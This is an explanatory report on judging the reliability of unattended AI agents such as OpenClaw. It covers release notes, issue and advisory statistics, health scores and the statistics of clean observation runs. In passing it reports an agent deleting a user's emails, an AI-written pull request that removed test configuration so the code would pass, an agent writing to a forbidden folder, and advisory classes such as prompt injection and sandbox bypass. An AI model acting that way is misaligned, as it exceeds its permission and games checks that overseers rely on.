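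An OpenClaw update in May 2026, version 2026.5.5, caused a more obvious problem. Its repair command rewrote login settings that were already valid. According to the notes for the next release, *npm openclaw 2026.5.6*, this could break setups that logged in through a ChatGPT account, or switch them to a different login method. Clawspiral's *OpenClaw v2026.5.6* (2026) reports that the fix came out within a day. Users whose settings had already changed also had to run a command to restore them, so an agent that updated itself overnight could have stayed locked out even after installing the fix.

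### What to read in place of the number

Release notes are the best place to start. For an unattended agent, the important entries are breaking changes and any new defaults for permissions, memory or the model. Owners can't check everything, though. OpenClaw's *Release notes* report 1,186 pull requests in version 2026.9.1. If 1% of them introduced a fault, the release would contain about twelve new faults.

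Past release notes also show how often the project makes breaking changes. A project with four in the last three months will need its owner's attention roughly every three weeks. A project with none may be stable, or its maintainers may not label breaking changes, so it helps to check whether users have reported any missing from the notes.

A hotfix soon after a release is harder to interpret. OpenClaw's quick repair is evidence that a harmful change got past the project's tests, but also that its maintainers respond fast. Hotfixes are a bad sign mainly when they repeatedly undo the previous release. Waiting a few days before updating avoids some of these problems, but it leaves users exposed if the update closes a security hole. Waiting would have spared users OpenClaw 2026.5.5, but not Claude Code's reasoning bug, which lasted 15 days.

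It also matters whether maintainers still fix older versions. Ubuntu supports its long-term releases for five years and the others for nine months, and the date in the version number lets users work out when support ends. If a project fixes vulnerabilities only in its newest release, users have to accept every other change in that release to get the fix.

Owners who want to choose when changes arrive need to be able to pin versions, which means telling the installer to use one exact version. For example, the Codex release notes give an installation command ending in "@0.79.0". Semantic versioning forbids developers from changing a published release, so a pinned version should always contain the same code. The libraries it depends on may still change unless they are pinned too, usually in a lockfile, which records the exact version of every package. Pinning also keeps out security fixes until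 the owner updates.

The model's version needs to be pinned separately from the agent software's. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026), written for industrial plants, recommends recording the model's exact identifier with every decision and replaying a set of past faults after each update. Chishti and colleagues suggest setting a separate pass mark for each kind of risk, such as 95% for database code, 100% for correct data formats and no security violations, so that an improvement in one area can't hide a failure in another. They say they chose the thresholds in their own trial by intuition.

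*Recursive Governance* (2026) is stricter and proposes suspending an agent after any change of model version until it passes validation again. But that rule works only if somebody knows the model has changed. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) also recommends canary tests, a few fixed cases chosen to reveal a change in the model's characteristic behaviour. An owner whose provider offers no pinned model could run these tests before each night's work and not start the agent if the results look different.

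## What open issues, pull requests and security advisories show

Most open-source agents have a public tracker for issues and pull requests, and many publish security advisories. These records provide more evidence about the software's condition than its version number does, but the totals are easy to misread, since an agent with thousands of open issues may be more dependable than one with three.

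### Why raw counts mislead

A popular agent collects more reports than an obscure one with the same faults. Suppose a fault spoils one run in 1,000, and users report one spoiled run in twenty. If 100,000 people run the agent every night for a month, the fault occurs about 3,000 times and leads to about 150 reports. If only 50 people run it, there is a 93% chance that nobody reports the fault. *G-Issue* (Reza, Mahmud and Badreddin, 2026) reports that, among ten long-running projects, the more popular repositories tended to have more issues.

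The count also depends on what a project lets people post. A tracker that accepts questions and feature requests lists more issues than one that sends them to a forum, and a company that records its bugs privately may have an empty public tracker. Maintainers can also fix a vulnerability without publishing an advisory. Anyone can now use AI to generate a plausible bug report in seconds, whether or not the bug exists, which further distorts the count.

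The number of open issues can fall without any improvement in the software. Many projects run a bot that closes issues after a period without new comments, whether or not anyone has fixed the reported fault.

### Better measures and how to compute them

| Measure | How to compute it |
|---|---|
| Confirmed bugs per month | Count new issues that a maintainer has reproduced, accepted as a bug or fixed, leaving out duplicates |
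| Age of the oldest severe bug | Sort the open bugs by date and find the oldest that could destroy data, bypass a permission or leak a password |
| Time to first reply | Median time from an outsider's report to a maintainer's first comment, ignoring bots and counting unanswered reports as still waiting |
| Share closed by a fix | Closed bugs with a linked, merged pull request ÷ all closed bugs |
| Share reopened | Fixed bugs that somebody later reopened ÷ all fixed bugs |
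| Reviewed share | Merged pull requests that a person other than the author approved ÷ all merged pull requests |
| Concentration | Smallest number of people who together merged half of the last three months' pull requests |

GitHub's search can filter issues and pull requests by date, label and state. Each issue's page shows who replied, who closed it and usually which pull request fixed it. For a large tracker, a random sample is enough for most of these measures.

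Suppose users open 400 issues in three months and an owner reads 100 of them, chosen at random. Thirty are confirmed bugs, so the full 400 include about 120, give or take 30. Of the 30 in the sample, the tracker shows 22 as closed and 8 as open. Maintainers fixed only 12 of the 22 closed bugs (55%), and a bot closed the other 10 for inactivity, so the closed count overstates how many bugs were fixed.

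Leaving out unanswered reports makes maintainers look faster than they are. If they answer 45 of 100 reports within a day, another 10 within a week and the rest never, the median response time is under a day for the answered reports but between a day and a week for all 100. Who wrote the report also matters. Reza and colleagues cite an earlier study of 4,000 repositories in which issues from the community stayed open for 39 days on average, compared with 5.9 days for issues from the project's own team.

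The average lifetime of an issue can make a team that neglects old bugs look better than one that fixes them. In the ten projects that Reza and colleagues studied, it ranged from 37 days for Skywalking, a monitoring tool, to 1,220 days for the Spring Framework, which is used to build Java applications. The average covers only closed issues, so resolving a ten-year-old bug raises it. The age of the oldest open severe bug doesn't have this problem, although the owner may have to search for words such as "deleted" because maintainers don't always label severity.

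A high share of reopened bugs suggests that fixes don't last. Users often file a new issue instead of reopening the old one, so a search for "regression" can find recurring bugs that this share misses. The share of pull requests marked as reviewed is only an upper limit on how much of the code people have read, and it means little for companies that develop in private and publish only the finished code.

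These measures have no standard pass mark. They are most useful for comparing a project with its own past, because user numbers and maintainers' habits usually vary less within one project over time than between two projects.

### OpenClaw's record in 2026

OpenClaw, the personal assistant that deleted Summer Yue's emails, has an unusually large public record for young software. Peter Steinberger started it as a weekend project in November 2025. By 26 August 2026, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*, its repository had about 388,000 stars (user bookmarks), 81,000 forks (copies of the repository) and more than 80,000 commits (recorded changes to the code). It had averaged about 290 commits a day, far more than one person could review.

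*ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of OpenClaw contributors had grown from one to more than 1,800 by late April. Far fewer people were responsible for releases. According to OpenClaw's own account, *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, Steinberger handled them alone at first and later shared the work with one employee of the project's foundation.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, collected the 602 security advisories that OpenClaw published between 31 January and 15 May 2026. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) had counted 470 by 15 April and divided them into three waves. Together the two counts show how the pace changed:

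| Period in 2026 | Advisories | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January – 16 February | 73 | 4.3 |
| 17–28 February | 150 | 12.5 |
| 1 March – 15 April | 247 | 5.4 |
| 16 April – 15 May | 132 | 4.4 |

OpenClaw's own total of 535 by 30 April falls between the two counts. The project had received 1,309 reports since 10 January and closed 746 of them (57%) as invalid. Reports that claimed "critical" severity were the least reliable, and OpenClaw closed 95 of those 109 as invalid.

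Other sources give very different totals because they count different things. Li and colleagues cite public trackers that listed just over 100 advisories by April. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) found 629 on 23 September, counting only advisories that GitHub's staff had reviewed. Anyone comparing two agents needs figures that follow the same rule, because otherwise the difference may come only from how the advisories were counted.

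Security issues in the ordinary tracker need the same care. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) covers 358 OpenClaw issues with a security label. Two people read each issue independently, and a third settled disagreements. Only 180 described a concrete security problem, so counting labels would have given nearly twice the true number. Of those 180, 137 were closed and 43 were still open. The study didn't test whether attackers could exploit these problems, and the closed issues weren't necessarily fixed.

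### What the advisories were about

For their audit, Zhang and colleagues needed the faulty code as well as the advisory. They found the fix for each advisory, where they could, and took the version of the code just before it. This gave them usable code for 446 of the 602 advisories. Twelve were critical, 134 high, 250 medium and 50 low in severity. The researchers sorted the weaknesses into five classes:

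| Class | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Prompt handling | Untrusted text gets into the model's instructions or memory, for example through the name of a folder |
| Tool and skill execution | Text from the model or a user changes which command runs, which file it affects or which add-on the agent loads |
| Permission and isolation | An action reaches outside the folder or sandbox that should contain it |
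| Network and communication | The agent contacts an address it shouldn't, or writes a password into a log or error message |
| Authentication and authorization | The software carries out a request without properly checking who sent it |

The most common weakness was authorization bypass, with 77 advisories. Path traversal, where a crafted file path leads outside the permitted folder, had 31, and command injection, where text meant as data runs as a command, had 30. Like about half of the framework bugs, these are ordinary programming mistakes. They do more harm in an agent like OpenClaw because every part of it runs with all the privileges of the person who started it.

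Standard scanning tools missed most of these weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues ran two widely used scanners, Semgrep and CodeQL, on the code behind the 217 advisories published from April onwards. Together the scanners flagged 31%. After the researchers added rules written for agents, Semgrep flagged 67% and CodeQL 75%. These figures are generous, because a warning anywhere in a file that the fix later changed counted as a detection. A clean result from a general-purpose scanner is therefore weak evidence that an agent's code is safe.

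The new rules also raised many false alarms. On OpenClaw's code as it stood on 5 June, they helped produce about 3,500 warnings in one scanner and 3,800 in the other. The researchers checked 50 of the warnings by hand, and only six pointed to code with the reported weakness. At that rate, someone who reported every warning to the maintainers would send about seven false reports for each true one.

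### Weak code or close scrutiny?

The advisories are evidence of weak code. A third of the 446 were high or critical in severity. The agent-specific rules, which came only from advisories published before April, flagged 79% of those advisories and 75% of later ones when used with CodeQL, so the later advisories seem to involve much the same mistakes. Repeated faults can also point to a poor design. In *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, 77 of the 470 advisories concern the component that decides which commands may run. The paper traces this concentration to the assumption that software can judge a command's safety from its text. Owners of unattended agents rely on that component in place of a person.

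Akhond and colleagues found a similar pattern in different evidence. Access-control failures were the largest group in their sample of OpenClaw issues and Reddit posts, at 35% of all weaknesses. The OpenClaw project acknowledges having fixed sandbox bypasses and mistakes in how the software handled approvals.

OpenClaw may have the most advisories in the database because so many people are looking for vulnerabilities in it. It calls itself the most-watched AI agent project in the world and describes a published vulnerability in it as "a career trophy" for the finder. Reporting has also increased across all software. Segal and colleagues counted 10,492 reviewed advisories in 2026 up to 23 September, compared with fewer than 3,700 in each of the three previous years. Most repositories in the database have only one advisory, though most of them probably had more than one vulnerability. TensorFlow,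 a long-established machine-learning library, has the second-highest count, with 421.

If a project had fixed the same 602 vulnerabilities without publishing advisories, its code would have been just as weak, but its public record would have shown no vulnerabilities. Publishing them is better for users, who can check whether they need to update.

The age of the faulty code would help separate the two explanations. A researcher could use the repository's history to check when the code behind recent advisories was written. If most of it dates from January, the project is working through a backlog, but if most of it dates from last month, developers are still adding vulnerabilities about as fast as others find them.

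Two teams can also search the same release independently to estimate how many vulnerabilities it contains. If one team finds 20, the other finds 25, and 10 are the same, the release contains roughly 20 × 25 ÷ 10 = 50. If only two are the same, the estimate rises to 250. Both estimates are probably too low, since two teams tend to find the same easy faults. Repeating the search on a rival agent, with the same teams and number of hours, would give a much fairer comparison than advisory counts.

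Without such tests, the evidence partly supports both explanations. Scrutiny explains why so many vulnerabilities are public, but they were already there, and OpenClaw's early code was clearly weak. The count doesn't show that OpenClaw is worse than agents that few people have examined. The fall from 12.5 advisories a day to 4.4 is encouraging, and the OpenClaw project says it now receives far fewer reports. That could mean that fewer faults remain, or that researchers have moved on.

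An owner who pinned OpenClaw to one release in mid-April could have been missing fixes for as many as 132 advisories a month later. The project's rules on which reports are invalid also matter to owners. The project assumes that one trusted person uses each agent, so it rejects reports of misuse by someone who already has access. A report that the project was right to reject may still describe a real danger for a team that shares one agent.

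### A project with three open issues

A short list of issues is normal for a small project. *SemRepo* (Rafay, Susanti and colleagues, 2026) covers 197,566 repositories linked to research papers. The average repository had about three contributors and had received 27 issues in its lifetime, and 72% of all issues were closed.

Suppose a small agent has 40 users, one maintainer, three open issues and no advisories. Monthly rates and percentages are useless here because a single new report would change them sharply, but an owner can read all three issues in a few minutes. One might be a question, another a feature request, and the third a report that the agent wrote to a folder its settings had put off limits. If nobody has replied to that report in four months, the project looks much worse than OpenClaw on two of the measures above, despite having so few open issues.

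If instead the maintainer answered all three within a day and none is severe, that reflects well on the maintainer but is little evidence that the code is reliable. A small agent may have fewer faults because it has less code and often fewer permissions. With only 40 users, though, the tracker almost certainly doesn't contain the rare ones yet. The lack of advisories is equally uninformative if the project has never explained how to report a vulnerability privately.

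OpenClaw's users know about hundreds of faults and can install the fixes. The small agent's owner has to find out almost everything through testing.

### AI-written reports and pull requests

Maintainers now spend much of their time sorting contributions generated with little thought. In January 2026 the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for bug reports. According to OpenClaw's account, they had received too many that sounded technical but described nothing an attacker could exploit. OpenClaw cites similar reports about its own software, such as claims that it is vulnerable because "the agent runs commands". Its maintainers wrote down which behaviour they expect and which would breach security, so that they can close such reports quickly. A bot called ClawSweeper also helps them sort issues and pull requests.

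Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular repositories for pull requests that maintainers had marked as "slop", meaning low-quality AI output, and found 1,786 in 76 repositories. The monthly number rose from 13 in September 2025 to a peak of 342 in May 2026. Maintainers merged only 11 of the 1,786 and closed half of the rejected ones within about six hours.

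The true number is certainly higher, because the search found only pull requests with a telltale word in the title or label. Two repositories, Hugging Face's Transformers and the Python library Click, accounted for 42% of those it found. They may attract more slop than others, or their maintainers may label it more diligently.

In 439 cases the maintainers gave no reason. In the others they most often cited a breach of the project's rules on AI (141 cases), changes that made no sense (122), or just the impression that AI had written the code (117). Some reasons were more concrete, such as a pull request that had removed the project's automated test configuration so that the code would pass. Only 14% of contributors had disclosed at the outset that they used AI. Maintainers who judge by appearance probably reject some good work too, although only 4% of contributors objected.

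Quick rejections can make a project look more responsive than it is. If maintainers close 300 worthless pull requests within a day and each of 100 serious ones after two weeks, the median time to close is less than a day. An owner can get a better idea of how long a real fix takes by measuring only the merged pull requests.

OpenClaw's maintainers told GitHub that some contributors had opened hundreds of pull requests with automated systems that searched the tracker for issues to work on. Others copied existing pull requests to collect badges for merged work, because the maintainers had treated those badges as a sign of trustworthiness. The maintainers now look for evidence of thought and testing, such as screenshots or a transcript of the contributor's conversation with the agent. They don't reject a contribution just because AI wrote it. GitHub reports that many of the merged first contributions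 came from people who weren't developers, and that maintainers often finish such changes themselves.

Experienced developers can produce much more with AI without an obvious drop in quality. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) covers 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reverted did not rise. But if that share stays constant, twice as many changes lead to twice as many reverts. A team that used to merge 1,000 changes a month and revert 20 would now merge 2,000 and revert 40, and an agent that depends on that code would break twice as often. Reverts also leave out the mistakes that nobody noticed.

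More code doesn't necessarily mean more finished software. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. With a 180% increase, developers do more than twice as much coding per release as before. OpenClaw's 80,000 commits therefore show a lot of activity but are a poor measure of progress.

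AI also helps fix vulnerabilities. Segal and colleagues found signs that coding agents were involved in the fixes for 469 advisories, 249 of them high or critical severity. GitHub took about 22 days on average to review these advisories, compared with 19 for others from the same months, a difference that could be due to chance. Review time doesn't measure whether the fixes worked, but there is no reason to distrust a project just because agents write some of its patches.

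### Do health scores predict defects?

Several tools summarize a repository's condition in one number. The best known is Scorecard, from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. It runs up to 18 automated checks, such as whether people review code before merging it and whether the project has a security policy. Each check gives a score from 0 to 10, and the overall score is a weighted average in which a critical check counts four times as much as a low-risk one.

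Some checks reward activity more than quality. According to *Forecasting the Maintained Score from the OpenSSF Scorecard* (2026), a project gets the top score for maintenance if it has had at least one commit a week over the past 90 days. A finished tool that needs no changes would therefore score lower than a project that breaks something every week and repairs it the next.

Studies disagree about whether a high score goes with fewer vulnerabilities. In *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?*, Zahan, Shohan and colleagues (2022) examined 2,422 JavaScript and Python packages and found that each extra point on the overall score went with about 0.5 more reported vulnerabilities. The score explained only 4% of the variation between packages. The researchers suggest that popular packages may have both better practices and more people searching them for faults, which is the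 same difficulty as with OpenClaw's advisories.

A larger study, *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption* (Zahan and Williams, 2025), tried to remove the effect of popularity by comparing JavaScript packages of similar size, age and popularity, drawn from a set of 146,951. Packages with above-median Scorecard scores had about two fewer known, unfixed vulnerabilities in their own code and the libraries they use, a modest difference given that the average across all packages was 16. Part of that difference may arise because Scorecard's standard formula includes a check for unfixed vulnerabilities. In the same comparison, the high-scoring packages took about 75 days longer to replace vulnerable libraries, although a simpler analysis had found the opposite.

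*AgOSS* (2026) found no significant link between Scorecard results and the number of vulnerabilities in agricultural software. It scored only 66 repositories, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

These studies count known vulnerabilities, and Scorecard does not check how an agent behaves. Scorecard's individual checks are more useful to an owner than its overall score because the owner can act on them. For example, if a project has no security policy, the owner can ask the maintainers how to report a vulnerability before relying on the agent.

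### Stars and popularity

A repository's star count is prominent but easy to fake. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (2024) identified 18,617 repositories with fake-star campaigns, involving some 301,000 accounts. An agent that gains thousands of stars in a week but hardly any issues or outside contributors deserves suspicion, since real users tend to ask questions and run into bugs.

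Genuine stars record past interest and may remain long after work on a project has stopped. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, examined 28 tools for testing machine-learning systems. CleverHans had more than 6,400 stars, but nobody had changed its main code in the 180 days before the researchers checked in January 2026. Only five of the 28 tools had any changes to their main code in that period. An inactive tool may still work well, but if a new model or operating system breaks it, its users may have to fix it themselves.

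## What a trouble-free observation period proves

Public records describe software that other people use for other work. An owner can get more direct evidence from an observation period, when someone monitors the agent and its autonomy doesn't change. Suppose an agent enters a company's supplier invoices into its accounts, one invoice per run and 20 runs a day. A bookkeeper checks every entry for two weeks and finds no errors. The owner now wants to stop the checks and let the agent pay the invoices too.

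Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, call this kind of reasoning "confidence bootstrapping". Some initial confidence justifies a little operation, and a safe record then justifies more. They study self-driving cars, and they warn that intuition is a poor guide to how much confidence a clean record deserves. For the invoice agent, the argument needs five premises:

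1. The agent did enough runs for a failure to show up.
2. The bookkeeper would have noticed a failure.
3. The coming invoices resemble the past ones.
4. The agent has not changed.
5. Permission to pay adds no new kind of failure.

### How many clean runs are enough

Let p be the unknown probability that a run fails, and assume for now that the runs are independent. Each run succeeds with probability 1 − p, so n runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. A high p makes a long clean record unlikely. The usual convention is to rule out any p that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The largest p that remains satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives

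p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For large n, this is about 3/n, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small.

| Clean runs | Time at 20 runs a day | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3 days | 4.9% |
| 280 | 2 weeks | 1.1% |
| 600 | 30 days | 0.5% |
| 3,000 | 5 months | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 4 years | 0.01% |

After two weeks without an observed failure, an agent could still have a true failure rate of about one every five days. The rate may be far lower, but dividing failures by runs gives an estimate of zero, which Bishop and colleagues consider likely to be optimistic. They recommend using an upper bound on the failure rate instead.

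*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) points out that "confidence" has radically different meanings in classical and Bayesian statistics. The 95% confidence in this bound is the classical kind. It means that an agent with a failure rate of 1.1% would get through 280 runs without failing only about one time in twenty, so a company that tried out twenty such agents should expect about one of them to pass. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that this particular agent fails in fewer than 1.1% of runs.

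Two weeks of observation are much better for exposing a bad agent than for proving that an agent is very good. An agent that fails in 5% of its runs has less than a one-in-a-million chance of completing 280 runs without a failure.

### What one failure does to the bound

If the bookkeeper finds one wrong entry in n runs, the bound becomes the failure rate p at which the chance of seeing at most one failure is 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1) = 0.05 gives about 4.7/n. For 280 runs, the bound rises from 1.1% to 1.7%.

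To rule out a failure rate of 1%, an owner needs 299 runs with no failures, 473 with one, or 628 with two. At 20 runs a day, the first failure lengthens the trial by about nine days. These figures assume the owner fixed the number of runs in advance. An owner who keeps extending the trial until the result looks good will pass too many bad agents.

Restarting the count after each failure is worse. An agent that fails in 1% of runs has a 5% chance of completing 299 runs in a row without a failure. If its owner discards each failed attempt and starts again, the agent has about a 50% chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts, even though it has not improved. The owner therefore has to count every failure of an unchanged agent.

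The count also gives a misspelled supplier name the same weight as an invoice booked to the wrong company. It's better to define severe failures before the trial and count them separately. One misspelling and no severe failures in 280 runs would give an upper bound on the failure rate of 1.7% for all failures and 1.1% for severe ones.

### Failures that nobody noticed

Suppose the bookkeeper notices a failure with probability d. A run then produces a noticed failure with probability pd. A clean record limits pd to about 3/n, so the failure rate itself could be as high as

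p ≈ 3/(nd).

If the bookkeeper notices half the failures, the bound after 280 runs is 2.1%. If the bookkeeper notices one in ten, it is 11%. The owner has to measure d, the share of failures noticed, separately from the clean record, because a perfect agent and an inattentive bookkeeper produce the same record. It will also differ between kinds of failure, since a crash is easier to notice than an invoice with two digits swapped.

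Some failures also take time to discover. If a supplier usually needs a week to complain about a wrong entry, most complaints about the last week of a two-week trial will arrive after the trial ends. The owner can either count only the first 140 runs, which gives a bound of 2.1%, or wait another week before closing the count.

Supervision can hide failures too. If a bookkeeper corrects an account number before the agent saves it, the run still counts as a failure, because the entry would have been wrong without the correction. Safety monitors in cars raise the same difficulty. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, note that a safe outcome after a car brakes doesn't necessarily show that it needed to brake. An assessor has to work out from the log what would have happened without the intervention.

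That requires a detailed log. In principle, Salako and Muhammad would record every decision, along with the software version, the conditions at the time and the inputs needed to judge the decision later. They found that if the records omit the type of each failure, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to be cautious. In one of their examples, a monitor makes 50,000 decisions and four errors, two of them needless interventions and two missed dangers. A log that recorded only "four errors" would read the same if all four had been missed dangers.

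### Why similar runs count for less than their number

The formula assumes that runs are independent, but failures tend to cluster. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) reviews several reasons for this. Inputs that trigger a fault often arrive close together, and a first failure can corrupt the software's internal state, making another more likely. An agent that keeps a memory file is vulnerable to the second problem because one wrong note can mislead every later run.

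Suppose all 20 invoices on a given day come from one supplier in one layout, so that the agent gets either all of them right or all of them wrong. Two weeks then contain 14 independent trials instead of 280, and the bound is 19%. Most cases lie between these extremes. A formula from survey sampling gives a rough idea of the effective number of runs:

effective runs = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)r),

where m is the number of runs in a batch and r is the correlation between their outcomes. With batches of 20 and a correlation of only 0.1, the 280 runs are worth about 97, and the bound is 3%. With a correlation of 0.5 they are worth about 27, and it is 11%.

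More runs without failure don't always add confidence. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) compares two ways to calculate confidence in a system that never fails during testing. Confidence grows towards certainty if the assessor assumes that the runs are independent. But if the assessor allows for dependence and takes the worst case consistent with their prior beliefs, confidence grows more slowly, peaks and eventually falls towards zero.

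A small example shows how this odd result can arise. Suppose the owner is 95% sure that the agent is good, meaning that each run has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of failing. The owner gives a 5% chance to a hidden flaw that depends on lasting conditions, such as the size of the company's archive. A flawed agent fails every time in 10% of the possible conditions and never fails in the rest. As long as conditions stay the same, it therefore has a 90% chance of a clean record of any length. A good agent has a 97% chance of completing the fortnight's 280 runs without a failure. A clean fortnight therefore lowers the probability of a flaw only from 5% to 4.6%.

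After 30,000 clean runs, the suspicion would be 49%. By then even the good agent would probably have failed at least once, so the flaw is a better explanation for the perfect record. The effect disappears if the owner also allows that the agent might almost never fail, so it's no reason to distrust every long clean record. The result for the first fortnight is more practical, because it shows that repeating similar runs does little to rule out a fault that appears only under different conditions.

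Summer Yue's trial of OpenClaw on a small inbox had this weakness. A few very long sessions would have been a better test for instructions lost in compaction than several more weeks of short ones.

### Work that the trial didn't include

A bound applies to the mix of work in the trial. If ten of the 280 invoices were credit notes, which reduce what the company owes, the bound for credit notes is 26%. If none was in a foreign currency, the trial gives no bound for foreign-currency invoices. A company that has just signed its first overseas supplier can't rely on the overall figure of 1.1%.

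It matters how often difficult cases occur, as well as whether they occur at all. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) describes a self-driving car that stays in one city. Its software and the roads are the same in winter and summer, but rain, darkness and heavy traffic occur at different rates, so its failure rate can change with the season. In the accounts department, the end of the financial year might have a similar effect.

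A simple remedy is to list the kinds of work the agent will do and count the trial runs of each. If the trial contains 200 near-identical invoices and two corrections to old entries, the owner would learn much more from watching the agent make more corrections than from another fortnight of invoices.

### The limits of testing for rare failures

In civil aviation, a catastrophic failure must be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the life of an aircraft type. Regulators translate this into a probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour. By the 3/n rule, showing this through testing alone would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

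Two papers from 1993 made this difficulty well known. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini argued that the reliability required of the most critical software is often near or beyond the limit of the state of the art, and that demonstrating such reliability is more often the obstacle than achieving it. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Neither paper shows that such software is unsafe, but a system can be much less reliable than required and still pass every practical test.

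Industries have responded differently. According to Bishop and colleagues, Western aviation regulators ask only for evidence that developers followed high-quality practices, not for statistical proof that the software is free enough of design faults. The British nuclear regulator asks for this evidence too, along with independent checks that include statistical testing. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, recommends probabilistic testing but states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

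Few owners of agents need a failure rate as low as one in a billion. But the invoice agent would need four years to rule out a failure rate of one in 10,000 runs, and its model and harness would be long out of date by then. An observation period is therefore too weak to be the only evidence about failures that would ruin a company.

### Can earlier evidence shorten the wait?

Bayesians reply that nobody starts from complete ignorance. An assessor first assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, based on evidence such as the quality of the development work, and updates these probabilities as the runs come in. A full set of probabilities is hard to justify, so Bishop and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference, which needs only a partial statement, such as "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is at most one in 10,000". The method then finds the least favourable set of probabilities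 that fits the statement.

If the assessor is confident to degree θ that the failure rate is at most ε, and wants to show that it is no higher than b, the least favourable case puts the remaining probability just above b. After n clean runs, confidence in the claim is at least

θ(1 − ε)^n ÷ [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n].

The table shows how many clean runs the invoice agent needs for 95% confidence that it fails in at most 1% of runs, given a prior belief that it fails in at most one run in 10,000.

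| Prior confidence | Clean runs needed | Time at 20 runs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 296 | 15 days |
| 80% | 157 | 8 days |
| 90% | 76 | 4 days |

Good prior evidence can therefore reduce the observation period from two weeks to four days. The saving is similar for cars. By the classical calculation that Bishop and colleagues cite, a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that it is no worse than the average American driver. Someone who was already 90% confident that the car was a hundred times safer than the average driver would still need 69 million miles, a quarter of the distance.

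The weak point is the prior belief, because the formula gives a shorter trial even if that belief is only optimism. Being 90% sure that an agent fails at most once in 10,000 runs is a strong claim, and showing it from runs alone would take years. The evidence has to come from somewhere else, such as other users' records with the same model, harness and settings, or a harness that makes certain failures impossible. A high star count or a lack of security advisories is not enough.

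Even careful assessments can be badly wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples. In a workshop talk, Strigini (2025) showed how much a small doubt matters. Suppose 90% of newly certified airliner models have at most one accident in ten million flights, but 10% have one in every hundred flights. The risk on a flight in a new model is about one in a thousand, almost all of it from the chance that the certification was wrong. Early safe flights reduce that risk quickly, because an airliner that bad would soon have an accident.

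Failures also change the Bayesian result sharply. Salako and Zhao found that each additional failure greatly increases the testing required. Suppose the invoice agent completes 76 clean runs and fails on the next. An agent that fails once in 100 runs is a hundred times more likely to fail on a given run than one that fails once in 10,000. If those are the only two possibilities, the owner's confidence that the agent is the more reliable kind drops from 95% to 16%. An owner who used a favourable prior to shorten the trial has to accept this result too, and not switch back to the classical bound when that gives a better answer.

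Another way to shorten the wait is to require evidence for a shorter period of future operation. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) argues that a newly certified aircraft needs enough evidence for perhaps the first six months, when few aircraft of the type are flying, rather than for its entire lifetime. The record from those months then supports the next six months with a larger fleet.

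For the invoice agent, Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough version of this forecast. If we start by assuming that every failure rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely, the probability that the next m runs are clean after n clean ones is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 280 clean runs, the chance of another 280 is only about 50%. The owner can be 90% sure that about the next 31 runs will be clean, which covers a day and a half of work. The starting assumption is pessimistic for any agent worth trying, but under other assumptions too, confidence falls as the forecast covers more runs. If the owner raises the load to 100 invoices a day, the same 31 runs last less than a third of a day. Bishop and colleagues likewise found that a growing fleet uses up its safe period in less calendar time.

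### Which changes restart the count

Strictly speaking, after any change to the model, harness, settings or work, the earlier runs are not evidence about the current setup. But an owner who always followed that rule would discard a month of records after correcting a spelling mistake. The rules below are a reasonable compromise.

| Change | What to do with the count |
|---|---|
| New model, or signs that the provider has altered the current one | Restart it |
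| New harness release | Restart it, unless the changed code plainly has no effect on the agent's work |
| Edited standing instructions | Restart it for every task the instructions affect |
| Repair after a failure | Restart it, and keep the failed task as a test |
| New kind of work | Keep the old count and begin another for the new work |
| New tool or permission | Begin a count for the new actions, and restart the old one if the agent now does its old work differently |
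| More runs a day of the same work | Keep it, but watch for limits on memory, spending or requests |

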